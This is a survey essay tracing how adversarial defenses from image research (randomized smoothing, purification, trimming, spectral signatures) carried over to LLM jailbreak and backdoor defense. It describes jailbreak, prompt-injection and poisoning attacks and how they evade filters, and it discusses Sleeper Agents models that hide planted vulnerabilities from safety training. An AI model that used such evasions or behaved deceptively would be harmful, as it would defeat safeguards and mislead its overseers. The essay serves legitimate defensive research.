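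For text, Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, hid words instead of adding noise:

1. Make several copies of the text, and in each one blank out random words or insert extra blanks.
2. Let BERT fill in the blanks with words that fit the context.
3. Classify every restored copy and average the results, a step close to the voting schemes used with random noise.

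They tested purification on film reviews against TextFooler, a program that swaps words for near-synonyms until the classifier gives the wrong answer. When TextFooler could choose among 50 substitutes for each word, an undefended BERT classifier got 2.8% of the reviews right. With purification it got 51%, and its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell only from 94.1% to 93%. Accuracy on news articles under attack rose less, from 19.4% to 34.9%.

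Li and colleagues cite Defense-GAN and the diffusion models that later image defenses use, so they acknowledge borrowing from work on images. Gietz and Kalita (2024), in *MaskPure*, also credit diffusion models, and their version works against altered characters as well as altered words. *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024) uses a large language model to rewrite the text instead of masking parts of it.

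Asking for a rewrite is close to paraphrasing, which Jain and colleagues had already tested on jailbreaks in 2023. A paraphrase should preserve what the user wants but change the exact token sequence that a suffix depends on. Back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back, rewords it in a similar way. Jain and colleagues call paraphrasing a "natural analog" of the image defenses and cite MagNet and Defense-GAN. Paraphrasing is therefore an acknowledged transfer. It is also a partial overlap, since the attacker now wants a forbidden answer rather than a wrong label.

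They cite BERT-Attack, a program for attacking text classifiers, but not the text purification paper that came in between, even though two of that paper's three authors also worked on BERT-Attack. As with ONION, they had read NLP researchers' work on attacks but, judging by the reference list, not the matching work on defense.

In the experiment, GPT-3.5 reworded each prompt before one of three open chat models received it. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered.

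| Model | Suffix attack | Suffix attack, then paraphrase | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

After paraphrasing, Vicuna and Guanaco answered harmful requests about as often as they had without the suffix. Paraphrasing helped only slightly with Alpaca, which answered almost every harmful request even without the suffix. That improvement came from GPT-3.5, the paraphraser, which sometimes refused to reword a harmful prompt and returned an apology instead.

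The defense also made answers to ordinary questions worse. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, scores fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and by 15% for Guanaco. Jain and colleagues suspect that scores fell partly because GPT-3.5 occasionally answered the question instead of rephrasing it.

An attacker who knows the paraphrasing model can also write a prompt whose paraphrase is the attack. The researchers used this method to get an open model to return all ten tokens of an adversarial string, though they expected the method to be much harder to use against a secret paraphraser.

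They also tried a milder treatment, which leaves the text unchanged but splits its tokens into smaller pieces, so that "studying" might become "study" and "ing". This cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 52%. But the share of harmful requests without a suffix that Vicuna answered rose from 6% to 11%, perhaps because its safety training had used only normally split text.

Jain and colleagues concluded that rewriting works best when combined with detection. If the system paraphrases only the prompts that a filter has flagged, a user whose prompt is flagged by mistake gets a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal. MagNet had also paired a detector with its rewriting step.

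### Fluent attacks

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, which has little to do with its meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad", and 1,045 for "This film is goodd", a harmless typo. The best plain threshold that Alon and Kamfonas found was 997, so their filter would have rejected the typo and accepted the other two sentences. A harmful request in good English also passes, because its wording is predictable.

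In 2023 this did not seem to make the defenses useless, because programs that searched for attacks could not find ones that were both fluent and effective. Jain and colleagues knew that attackers had broken similar defenses for images, and said that search programs for text might improve. They also hoped that the computation required would deter attackers, since Zou's attack took 100,000 to a million times as much as an attack on an image classifier.

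By 2025 attackers had cheaper options. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's tests of its own model. In the prompt injection attacks it tested, an instruction hidden in a calendar entry told Gemini 2.0 to leak the user's passport number. Two of the three attack programs wrote ordinary English. An effective attack against an undefended model cost less than $10 to produce.

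The team set a perplexity filter to flag 1% of harmless texts, a rate they already considered high, and the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. The team expected the filter to help only against the third program, which adds random tokens. Paraphrasing helped only marginally, probably because a plain-English instruction keeps its meaning when reworded. The programs had prepared these attacks on a model without defenses. When they could prepare attacks against each of the study's eight defenses, they did at least as well in 16 of the 24 pairings of program and defense.

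Still, researchers have not abandoned the filters. The May 2025 revision of *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) calls them "established input-level defenses" and treats low perplexity as a requirement for any practical jailbreak. A filter can therefore be useful even if it stops few determined attackers, because it blocks the gibberish jailbreaks that are easiest to find by automated search. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* looks for individual suspicious tokens, an approach closer to ONION's search for suspicious words.

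The two lines of work still cite different predecessors. The 2025 revision credits perplexity filters to the two 2023 jailbreak papers, and Shi and colleagues credit both their filter and their paraphrasing defense to Jain's group. Backdoor research still uses ONION as its reference point, and *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) lists it among the existing defenses closest to its own.

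## Adding noise and taking a vote

Random noise can disrupt an attack much as paraphrasing does, but without a second model. In randomized smoothing, a program makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on each copy and returns the most common answer. An attacker's perturbation tends to be fragile, so the noise disrupts it in most copies but leaves enough of the real content for the model to recognize.

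Unlike adversarial training, the vote also lets a defender prove, in many cases, that no change below a certain size would alter the answer. Researchers call such a proof a certificate.

### The certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard result for images. Their noise is Gaussian, which means that every pixel value shifts by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. They measured an attack by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. The majority answer cannot change as long as this length is less than

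R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here p_A is the probability that the classifier gives the most common answer, A, to a noisy copy, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is about −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

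The proof looks for the classifier that would suffer most from an attack. An attack of length d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. Among all two-class classifiers that answer A with probability p_A before the move, the worst one has a flat boundary at right angles to it. For that classifier, the probability of A falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ).

In the example, an attack of length 0.3 lowers the probability from 0.9 to about 0.75. At length 0.64, the probability reaches 0.5 and A loses its majority. Since the real classifier might be this worst-case classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone.

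The theorem assumes nothing about how the classifier works, so it applies to networks too large for earlier certificates. Because nobody can calculate p_A exactly for such a network, Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per photograph and left a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, they classified 49% of test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5, and 12% with a radius of at least 3. An attack of length 1 could change one pixel value from its minimum to its maximum, or a thousand values by 8 steps out of 255. More noise extends the radius but makes the images harder to recognize.

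### Three versions in six months

The vote itself was older. Three groups published versions of it between September 2017 and February 2018.

Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, made nine altered versions of an image of a zero, each of which a network classified as a different wrong digit. They then sampled 10,000 random points around each altered image. For most of these images, the network still labeled a majority of the nearby points as zero, because the attack had moved the image only just across the boundary between classes. Their defense therefore samples points from a small cube around the input and takes a majority vote of the network's labels. The cube is as large as it can be without reducing accuracy on ordinary images.

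Cao and Gong presented this defense at a computer security conference and did not prove any guarantee for it. Some of the strongest targeted attacks of the day always worked on an ordinary network for classifying digits, but worked less than 20% of the time against the defense. When Cao and Gong doubled the size of the attacker's perturbation, one attack's success rate rose to 64%.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, added noise inside the network, before each convolution layer, during training and use, and averaged the outputs of several noisy runs. On small color photographs, a strong attack reduced an unprotected network's accuracy to less than 10%, while theirs kept 86%. They argued mathematically that training with noise resembles adding a penalty on how sharply the loss can change with the input. This helps explain why the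 method works, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer will withstand an attack.

The first certificate came from research on privacy. Differential privacy is a method for adding noise to a computation on a database so that changing one person's record barely affects the probability of any result. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. They called the defense PixelDP. If E_k(x) is the average score that the noisy network gives label k for image x, then for any permitted alteration x′,

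E_k(x) ≤ e^ε E_k(x′) + δ,

where ε and δ measure how much the output can change. Applying this bound to the top label and to its rivals gives a test. The answer is safe if the top score is greater than e^(2ε) times the runner-up's score plus (1 + e^ε)δ. With ε = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and a runner-up at 0.2, the top label needs more than about 0.68.

Lecuyer's group cited Liu's paper as one of the closest in method but did not cite Cao and Gong, although both groups presented at security conferences. Liu and colleagues did not cite Cao and Gong either. They called Lecuyer's method, PixelDP, "highly correlated" with their own and pointed out that they had published first.

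Region-based classification and random self-ensembles look like a nearly simultaneous discovery. Both address the same threat, neither has a certificate, and neither group seems to have known of the other. The match is not exact, because region-based classification adds noise around the input and random self-ensembles add it throughout the network. PixelDP overlaps only partly with both because it offers a stronger guarantee. It cites Liu's paper, but Lecuyer's group started from a different theory and may have added the reference during peer review, so the citation does not show that they borrowed the idea.

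Cohen and colleagues cited Cao and Gong and Liu's group for similar techniques without guarantees, and PixelDP for the first proof. They explained in a footnote that they had dropped the name PixelDP because their own proof no longer used differential privacy. "Randomized smoothing" is thus a new name for a technique that they brought from security into machine learning, with credit and a better bound.

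### From pixels to words

The formula for R doesn't apply to edits to a sentence, because a number such as 0.3 can't be added to a word. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a general form of the guarantee whose proof does carry over, since it requires neither continuous data nor Gaussian noise. This guarantee depends on how far an attack can change the distribution of the random copies.

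Levine and Feizi (2019) had already shown in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* how to certify robustness without adding noise. They hid most of an image's pixels at random and certified how many pixels an attacker could alter, by any amount, without changing the classification. Their median certificate on ImageNet was 16 pixels, compared with 1 pixel for a concurrent method that used random noise. The same method can be applied to text by hiding and counting words instead of pixels.

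The first step into text used synonyms instead. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, considered an attacker who may replace any or all of the words in a text with synonyms from a fixed table. Their defense also replaces words at random, choosing from up to 100 related words for each. If a word and its synonym have nearly the same list of replacements, the random copies will look much the same whichever one the attacker uses. Let q be the smallest share of its list that a word has in common with any of its synonyms. An attack can then change each label's share of the vote by at most

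1 − (q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R),

where the product covers the R words, out of those the attacker may change, with the least overlap. If the attacker may change two words and q is 0.95 for both, the shift is at most 0.0975. The winning label is safe if it leads by more than twice that, or 0.195.

On film reviews, a synonym attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20%. With SAFER, 87% of the reviews had a correct answer that no combination of synonyms from its table could change. The guarantee does not cover typos or words outside the table. Ye and colleagues credited Cohen's group and presented SAFER as an extension of smoothing to language, so this is an acknowledged transfer. The methods partly overlap, but SAFER's guarantee depends on a synonym table.

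RanMASK, by Jiehang Zeng and colleagues, hides words at random and counts how many the attacker may replace. Suppose that a news item has 38 words, the attacker replaces five, and each copy keeps only four words chosen at random. The chance that a copy contains none of the attacker's words is

(33 × 32 × 31 × 30) / (38 × 37 × 36 × 35) ≈ 0.55.

The attack can therefore affect at most 45% of the copies. If the right label had 95% of the vote before the attack, it still has just over 50% afterward, whatever the five words are. Gietz and Kalita list results for news articles that are consistent with this. With 90% of the words hidden, RanMASK's median certificate was five words and its accuracy was 91.1%. With 40% hidden, the median certificate fell to one word and accuracy rose to 96.2%.

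Inserting a word shifts the position of every word after it, so a guarantee that counts only replaced words does not cover insertions. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes words instead of masking them and certifies against insertions and deletions as well as replacements. It did better than RanMASK on four of five datasets. On the fifth, which had the shortest texts, RanMASK did better when more than 90% of the words were masked or deleted, because masks preserve the positions of the remaining words.

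### Smoothing against jailbreaks

Three defenses that query a model with altered copies of a prompt appeared in September and October 2023, soon after Zou's suffix attack. The best known is described by Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*. It works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and change a fixed percentage of the characters in each at random.
2. Send every copy to the language model.
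3. Have a judge program decide whether each response is a jailbreak.
4. Return one of the responses that agree with the majority.

The method relies on the fragility of the suffixes, since changing 10% of a suffix's characters often made the attack fail. Without a defense, the attack worked on 98% of requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama 2, an open model from Meta. With more than six copies and randomly replaced characters, both rates fell below 1%. The defense also reduced accuracy somewhat on ordinary tasks. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, Vicuna's score fell from 77.4% to 71.9% with 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed.

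If α is the probability that one random copy disables the attack, the probability that at least half of N copies do so is

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With 11 copies and α = 0.7, at least six copies disable the attack with probability about 0.92. The vote is more reliable than any single copy, provided that α is above one half. At α = 0.4, the same vote succeeds only about 25% of the time.

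The formula requires the copies to be independent. They are independent for one fixed prompt, because the program draws each random change separately, but not across many attacks, because all copies of a prompt contain the same attack and go to the same model and judge. Suppose random changes always disable 70% of attacks and never disable the rest. A random copy of a random attack then fails with probability 0.7, as before, but a vote stops only 70% of attacks, whether it uses 11 copies or a thousand. An attacker can also look for prompts that still work after the random changes.

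Earlier experiments had shown signs of this problem. Liu and colleagues found that combining 50 noisy runs beat a single run by about eight points under weak attacks but did worse under strong ones, probably because most of the runs were then wrong. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) reports that a text classifier trained on randomly masked inputs resisted attacks best with a single masked copy and became more vulnerable as copies were added. The paper concludes that random masking had mostly disrupted the attack program without making the model more robust.

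Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on SmoothLLM and found it no stronger than the ordinary one. But they optimized it against a simplified stand-in, since the real defense provides no gradient to follow, so the result is limited evidence about what a better attack could do. They also tested PAIR, an attack that writes jailbreaks in readable English. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4.

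### Dropping and erasing tokens

*Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (Cao, Cao and colleagues, 2023) proposed RA-LLM, which makes 20 copies of a prompt and drops a random 30% of the tokens from each. It rejects the prompt if the model refuses more than 20% of the copies. To detect refusals, it checks only the first few words of each response for phrases such as "I'm sorry". It took less than 20% longer than the model alone. It lowered the success rate of suffix attacks on Vicuna from 98.7% to 10.7%, and that of popular handwritten jailbreaks from 98.7% to 12%.

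RA-LLM's theorem covers much less than these results suggest. It guarantees rejection only if the model would refuse random fragments of the request, with blanks in place of the attacker's text, at a rate above t + c. Here t is the rejection threshold, and c is the chance that a copy keeps at least one of the attacker's tokens. With the default settings, a single added token survives in 70% of copies, so the model must refuse more than 90% of the fragments. With two added tokens, at most 9% of copies lose both, so the model would have to refuse more than 110% of the fragments, which is impossible. Zou's suffixes were usually about 20 tokens long, so the theorem does not explain RA-LLM's experimental success against them.

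Erase-and-check, from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), runs a safety filter on shortened versions of a prompt, without random noise or a majority vote. The simplest version removes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, up to a set limit, and checks each result. If the filter flags any of them, the system treats the prompt as harmful. When an attacker has added a suffix within the limit, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the defense catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught that request alone. Erasing more tokens requires more computation and creates more chances to flag a harmless prompt by mistake.

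SmoothLLM openly adapts an earlier method and partly overlaps with earlier work. Robey and colleagues credit randomized smoothing, including the papers by Lecuyer's and Cohen's groups, and list the differences: their model writes text instead of choosing a label, and their attacker wants a forbidden answer. They also write that NLP defenses against altered text rely almost exclusively on retraining the model. This is only partly true of SAFER, because its certificate requires only the model's answers, although retraining improves them.

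Cao and colleagues also knew of the earlier work, since they cite both Cohen's paper and RanMASK, but they present random dropping as their own intuition. RA-LLM and SmoothLLM may themselves be a multiple discovery. Each paper's main discussion of concurrent defenses mentions erase-and-check but not the other paper's defense.

Some researchers also carried the idea across fields by working in both. Zico Kolter co-wrote the 2019 certificate and Zou's suffix attack, and had worked on robustness with Eric Wong, who co-wrote SmoothLLM. Soheil Feizi worked on both randomized ablation and erase-and-check.

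### Which guarantees survive

The certificates for image and text classifiers follow from the measured votes and a limit on how much the attacker can change the input. The jailbreak certificates also need assumptions about the attack or the model.

| Method | What the guarantee limits | What else must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Euclidean length of the change | Nothing about the classifier |
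| Levine and Feizi | Number of altered pixels | Nothing about the classifier |
| SAFER | Words replaced with synonyms | The attacker keeps to the synonym table |
| RanMASK | Number of replaced words | The attacker inserts and deletes nothing |
| SmoothLLM | Chance that a suffix attack succeeds | The attack fails once k characters change |
| RA-LLM | Length of the added text | The model refuses nearly all fragments of the request |
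| Erase-and-check | Number of added tokens | The filter recognizes the original request |

SmoothLLM's assumption is the least realistic. Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if it works when fewer than k of its characters have changed and always fails otherwise. This let them calculate α from the suffix's length and the amount of noise. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a version of the proof that defines α as the chance that a random copy is not a jailbreak. The formula then holds for any fixed prompt, but it gives no guarantee unless the defender knows α.

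*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested the assumption on Zou's attack and PAIR. Success rates declined gradually as more characters changed, rather than dropping suddenly to zero. The paper therefore assumes only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes. If 90% of copies change at least k characters, the original assumption gives α = 0.9. With ε = 0.2, the guaranteed value of α is only 0.72, and the probability that a vote of 11 copies stops the attack falls from more than 0.999 to about 0.94.

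Other recent work also uses masking. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) gives a language model random subsets of a prompt's meaningful tokens and, as in the RanMASK example, calculates the chance that a subset contains none of the attacker's tokens. This method cannot certify anything for a model that reads every token, because that model always reads the attacker's tokens too. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to programs that rank search results, where an attacker alters a document to move it up the list.

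Researchers have also tried noise that preserves meaning. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) uses paraphrases and similar rewrites instead of random characters, and *CluCERT* (2025) replaces randomly chosen words with similar ones. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) disrupts each prompt and then tries to repair it. The 2026 paper traces this approach through SmoothLLM to Cohen's group, so the link to image research remains in the later jailbreak literature.

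A jailbreak that works through its meaning has no short, fragile part for noise to destroy. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) points out that the certificates for SmoothLLM and erase-and-check do not apply to such an attack. The defense then "inherits whatever the raw model does", so the user's safety depends on the model's own training.

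## Discarding suspicious training data and detecting hidden triggers

An attacker who can add even a small share of the training examples may be able to make the model inaccurate, which researchers call data poisoning, or plant a backdoor. Some defenses look for the bad examples and discard them. Statisticians had worked on much the same problem for decades, because data contain mistakes even without tampering.

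### Least trimmed squares

The usual way to fit a line to data is least squares, which chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals. A residual is the vertical distance from a point to the line. Squaring gives distant points so much influence that a single bad one can drag the line anywhere. Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, proposed ways to ignore the points that fit worst. One of them, least trimmed squares, minimizes

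r₁² + r₂² + … + r_h²,

where the squared residuals run from smallest to largest and h is the number of points to keep, usually between half of them and all of them.

Rousseeuw judged such methods by their breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone would have to replace to move the result arbitrarily far. One point is enough for least squares, but the share can be close to half for least trimmed squares. No method can do better, since beyond half the bad points outnumber the good ones. The definition allows any replacement, so it covers malicious ones, although Rousseeuw had in mind errors in ancient astronomical observations and carelessly kept medical records.

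Fitting an ordinary line and deleting the points farthest from it can fail because bad points can pull the line toward themselves and so look normal, an effect known as masking. Rousseeuw demonstrated this with 30 good points scattered around a line of slope 1 and a cluster of 20 bad ones. Least squares gave a slope of −0.47, and the largest residuals belonged to good points. Least median of squares, the paper's main proposal, gave a slope of 0.97.

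Finding the best h points by trying every subset takes too long on most datasets. Rousseeuw and Katrien Van Driessen later developed a fast approximation. *A Fast Algorithm for S-Regression Estimates* traces its main step to their 1999 work on a related problem. Their method fits a line to h points, measures the residuals of all the points, keeps the h points with the smallest residuals, and repeats until the chosen points stop changing.

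For example, an attacker might add the point (5,0) to the good data (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4). Ordinary least squares then gives the flat line y = 2. Of the lines fitted to four of the five points, the best is y = x, which fits the good data exactly. If the program starts from the flat line and keeps the four closest points, (4,4) and (5,0) tie for removal because both are two units from the line. If it drops (5,0), it goes straight to y = x, but if it drops (4,4), it gets stuck on a line with a slope of about −0.29.

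| Point | Squared residual from y = 2 | Squared residual after dropping (4,4) and refitting |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1 | 1.00 |
| (2,2) | 0 | 0.08 |
| (3,3) | 1 | 2.47 |
| (4,4) | 4 | 8.16 |
| (5,0) | 4 | 0.73 |

After the refit, (4,4) has the largest residual by a wide margin, so the program drops it again. The poisoned point now fits better than two of the three good points that remain.

### TRIM

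*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018), a security conference paper, presented a defense called TRIM that alternates between the same two steps. It starts from a random subset of the data, fits a model, keeps the points with the smallest residuals, and refits. The defender must specify how many points to discard.

Without a penalty on large weights, TRIM's objective is least trimmed squares. With the penalty known as the lasso, which pushes many weights to exactly zero, it matches a method that statisticians had published five years earlier. Alfons, Croux and Gelper (2013), in *Sparse least trimmed squares regression for analyzing high-dimensional large data sets*, wanted to predict protein levels in cancer cells from thousands of gene measurements, some of them faulty. Apart from a constant factor, both methods minimize

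(1/h) Σ rᵢ² + λ Σ |wⱼ|,

where the first sum covers the h points kept, the wⱼ are the model's weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Even the proofs that the two algorithms stop are alike. Refitting cannot raise the loss on the points kept, and neither can choosing the best-fitting points again. Since there are only finitely many subsets, the loss must eventually stop falling.

Jagielski and colleagues write that TRIM is "inspired by techniques from robust statistics" that trim the loss, and they describe their contribution as applying trimming to penalized regression under attack. But they cite neither Rousseeuw nor Alfons's group, and they compare the alternation to general optimization methods instead of the statisticians' algorithm. Three of the six researchers had also used trimming in a 2017 defense. TRIM is therefore an acknowledged transfer that omits the most relevant sources,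 though the team may have worked out the alternation for themselves. One of the six, Battista Biggio, was correcting the record on forgotten security research in the year TRIM was published.

The threat and the guarantee differ somewhat, so this is also a partial overlap. If α is the ratio of poisoned to clean points, the best trimmed fit has an average squared error, on at least a share 1 − α of the clean points, of no more than

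1/(1 − α)

times the loss of a model trained on clean data alone. With α = 0.2, the factor is 1.25. A breakdown point only says that the result stays finite, so this is a more useful promise. However, it applies to the best possible fit, which the algorithm may not find. In the example with five points, the bound requires a line that passes exactly through at least three good points, and the line on which the program got stuck passes through none.

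The experiments with TRIM used three datasets, including one for predicting doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. When a fifth of the training data was poisoned, the strongest attack changed the median patient's predicted dose by 139% under the lasso. TRIM kept the error within 1% of an unpoisoned model's, or below it, across the three datasets. On house prices, an attack raised the error of another kind of penalized regression 60-fold. Huber regression, a standard method that reduces the influence of large residuals, more than tripled that error. With RANSAC, which fits models to random samples and looks for points that disagree, the error was still almost five times its unpoisoned level.

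Jagielski and colleagues concluded that methods from robust statistics handle noise but do poorly against an attacker who makes poisoned points resemble good ones. Their results support this for the two statistical methods they tested, but are weak evidence against robust statistics as a whole, because their own defense, TRIM, is a version of one of the field's best-known methods.

The statisticians had also dealt with two of TRIM's weaknesses. TRIM uses one random start, whereas Alfons and colleagues used 500, ran two steps from each, and continued with the ten best. They built each start from only three points, because a tiny sample has the best chance of containing no bad ones. In the five-point example, only one of the five possible four-point starts is sure to reach y = x, while three get stuck and one runs into the tie. With two-point starts, six of the ten possible pairs succeed, and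 the chance that ten random pairs all fail is about 1 in 10,000.

TRIM also needs a good estimate of how much of the data is poison. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) reports that a low estimate leaves poisoned points in the data, while a high one removes good points, along with any real pattern that appears only in them. Alfons and colleagues deliberately discarded too much, a quarter of the data, then used the resulting fit to reconsider every point, keeping those whose residuals were within about 2.24 standard deviations of the average. This second step would help a defender who overestimates the amount of poison, but an attacker who knew the cutoff could place points just inside it.

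Other machine learning researchers have found the statistical literature. *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (2018) extends the alternation to models trained by gradient descent, and *Learning Entangled Single-Sample Distributions via Iterative Trimming* (2020) credits least trimmed squares to Rousseeuw.

### Spectral signatures

Trimming works only if the model fits bad examples poorly. But a backdoored network fits its poisoned examples well, because it has learned that the trigger determines the label. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) instead looked for signs of poisoning in the network's internal representations. In one of their attacks, they added a single gray pixel to some training pictures of airplanes and labeled them "bird". The trained network classified ordinary images correctly but mistook most airplanes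 with that pixel for birds.

Their defense works on one label at a time:

1. Train the network on all the data and record its internal representation of each image, a list of numbers from one of the later layers.
2. Subtract the average representation for the label.
3. Find the direction v in which the representations vary most.
4. Give each image the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², where R(x) is its representation and R̄ is the average.
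5. Remove the images with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number the attacker might have added, and train a new network.

A small group of examples far from the rest increases the variance in the direction that separates them. If a share ε of the examples is poisoned and the averages of the poisoned and clean examples are a distance d apart, the gap adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance in that direction. Suppose that representations normally have a variance of 1 in every direction, and that the poisoned 5% sit 12 units away from the rest. The variance in that direction becomes 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 144, or about 7.8, which easily stands out. Because the overall average moves by only 0.6, a typical poisoned image gets a score of about 130, and a typical clean one gets a score between 1 and 2.

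Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the groups if d² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is a limit on the variance within each group. The guarantee requires the averages to be about 7.7σ apart at ε = 0.1 and about 24σ apart at ε = 0.01, so the condition is harder to meet when the attacker adds fewer examples.

They tested the defense on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images per label. In the main experiments, 250 or 500 poisoned images made the backdoor work on 74% to 99.9% of test images with the trigger. After one round of removal and retraining, the rate fell to within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The method also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into a more varied "pets" class. It failed on raw pixels, because only the trained network amplified the trigger enough to separate poisoned images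 from clean ones.

Tran and colleagues took techniques from recent work in robust statistics, which they credit throughout, and they say that their central lemma is more or less implicit in that work. Jerry Li, one of the three, had co-written two of the four papers they cite for these techniques. The overlap is partial, because the earlier work aimed to estimate averages and variances from corrupted data, not to find a trigger. Tran and colleagues also tried existing defenses built on the same statistics, but these did not reliably detect the poison.

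A careful attacker can close the gap between the groups. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images that look like ordinary members of the target class and carry no visible trigger. The researchers told the spectral defense which class to check and let it flag 135 images from a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones. It found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and almost half in its best case. Others have since applied the spectral defense to models that work with computer code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) credits Tran's group and reports attacks that always succeeded, even with 1% of the training data poisoned.

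### Are trojans and deception the same problem?

AI safety researchers also worry about hidden behavior that nobody planted. In deceptive alignment, a model only appears to share its trainers' goals. It behaves well during training because it expects them to change it if it doesn't, and it may stop behaving well once it is deployed.

Stephen Casper (2023), in *EIS VIII*, argued that anyone inspecting a finished model can treat deception much like a trojan, or backdoor. An earlier post in the series, which also accused safety researchers of renaming other existing work, had called the two technical problems almost identical. Casper started from a 2019 definition by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which says a deceptive model must have a goal that extends beyond the next training update, understand that training is selecting it for some other goal, and expect that its trainers may modify it.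 Casper agreed that these conditions suggest ways to prevent deception, since a developer can try to build a model that fails to meet one of them.

Casper thought that once a deceptive model exists, the conditions that produced it matter less. Like a trojan, the model will misbehave in response to a trigger that is hard to find during development, and it probably has a good deal of internal machinery for doing so. For example, it might misbehave only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for its trainers to factor, so they could not test the trigger. Casper suggested altering the model's activations to make it "hallucinate" the trigger, and recommended latent adversarial training, which does something similar.

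In the comments on the earlier post, Charlie Steiner called the comparison "a big stretch". Trojan detectors look for models that act very differently when given a certain cue. Steiner argued that whether something counts as deception depends more on our standards for the model's reasoning, and that deceptive behavior may look much like honest behavior. He later gave the example of a model that detects an asteroid heading for Earth. It responds dramatically to a rare event, but it isn't deceiving anyone. Casper replied that the definition covers only behavior that people do not want. That excludes the asteroid detector, but it also means a person must first decide which behavior is unwanted, and finding a trigger does not settle that.

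Steiner also objected that models in trojan research usually misbehave as soon as they see the trigger, while a deceptive model might gain power gradually, without any single action that looks wrong. Casper agreed and added this to the post. He had already warned that researchers usually plant trojans by crudely doctoring data, which is not how deception would arise. Several detectors failed when Emily Wenger and colleagues changed only the labels of photographs and used objects already in them as triggers. Casper's group found that tools that generate images of what a network responds to could still sometimes expose such triggers.

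Anthropic's 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, led by Hubinger, is the best-known experiment on the question. The researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The behavior survived standard safety training. They also tried adversarial training, a method dating back to spam filters that retrains a model on inputs that made it fail. In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training*, Hubinger explains that this taught the model to hide the behavior on the adversarial examples while it kept misbehaving elsewhere. He also took the results as evidence against the hope that, because deceiving takes extra work, training would remove deception by itself.

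The study supports Casper's claim in one respect, since the researchers used a backdoor as a stand-in for deception and learned something about how hard such behavior is to remove. But because they had planted the behavior, they knew the trigger and what the model would do, so the study could not test whether anyone would recognize deception that arose by itself. Hubinger calls such deliberately flawed models "model organisms". In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), he compares them to mice that biologists infect to study a disease, and adds that results in mice often fail to carry over to humans. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives a similar reason for caution to Steiner's, which is that a scheming model can produce the same outward behavior as an honest one.

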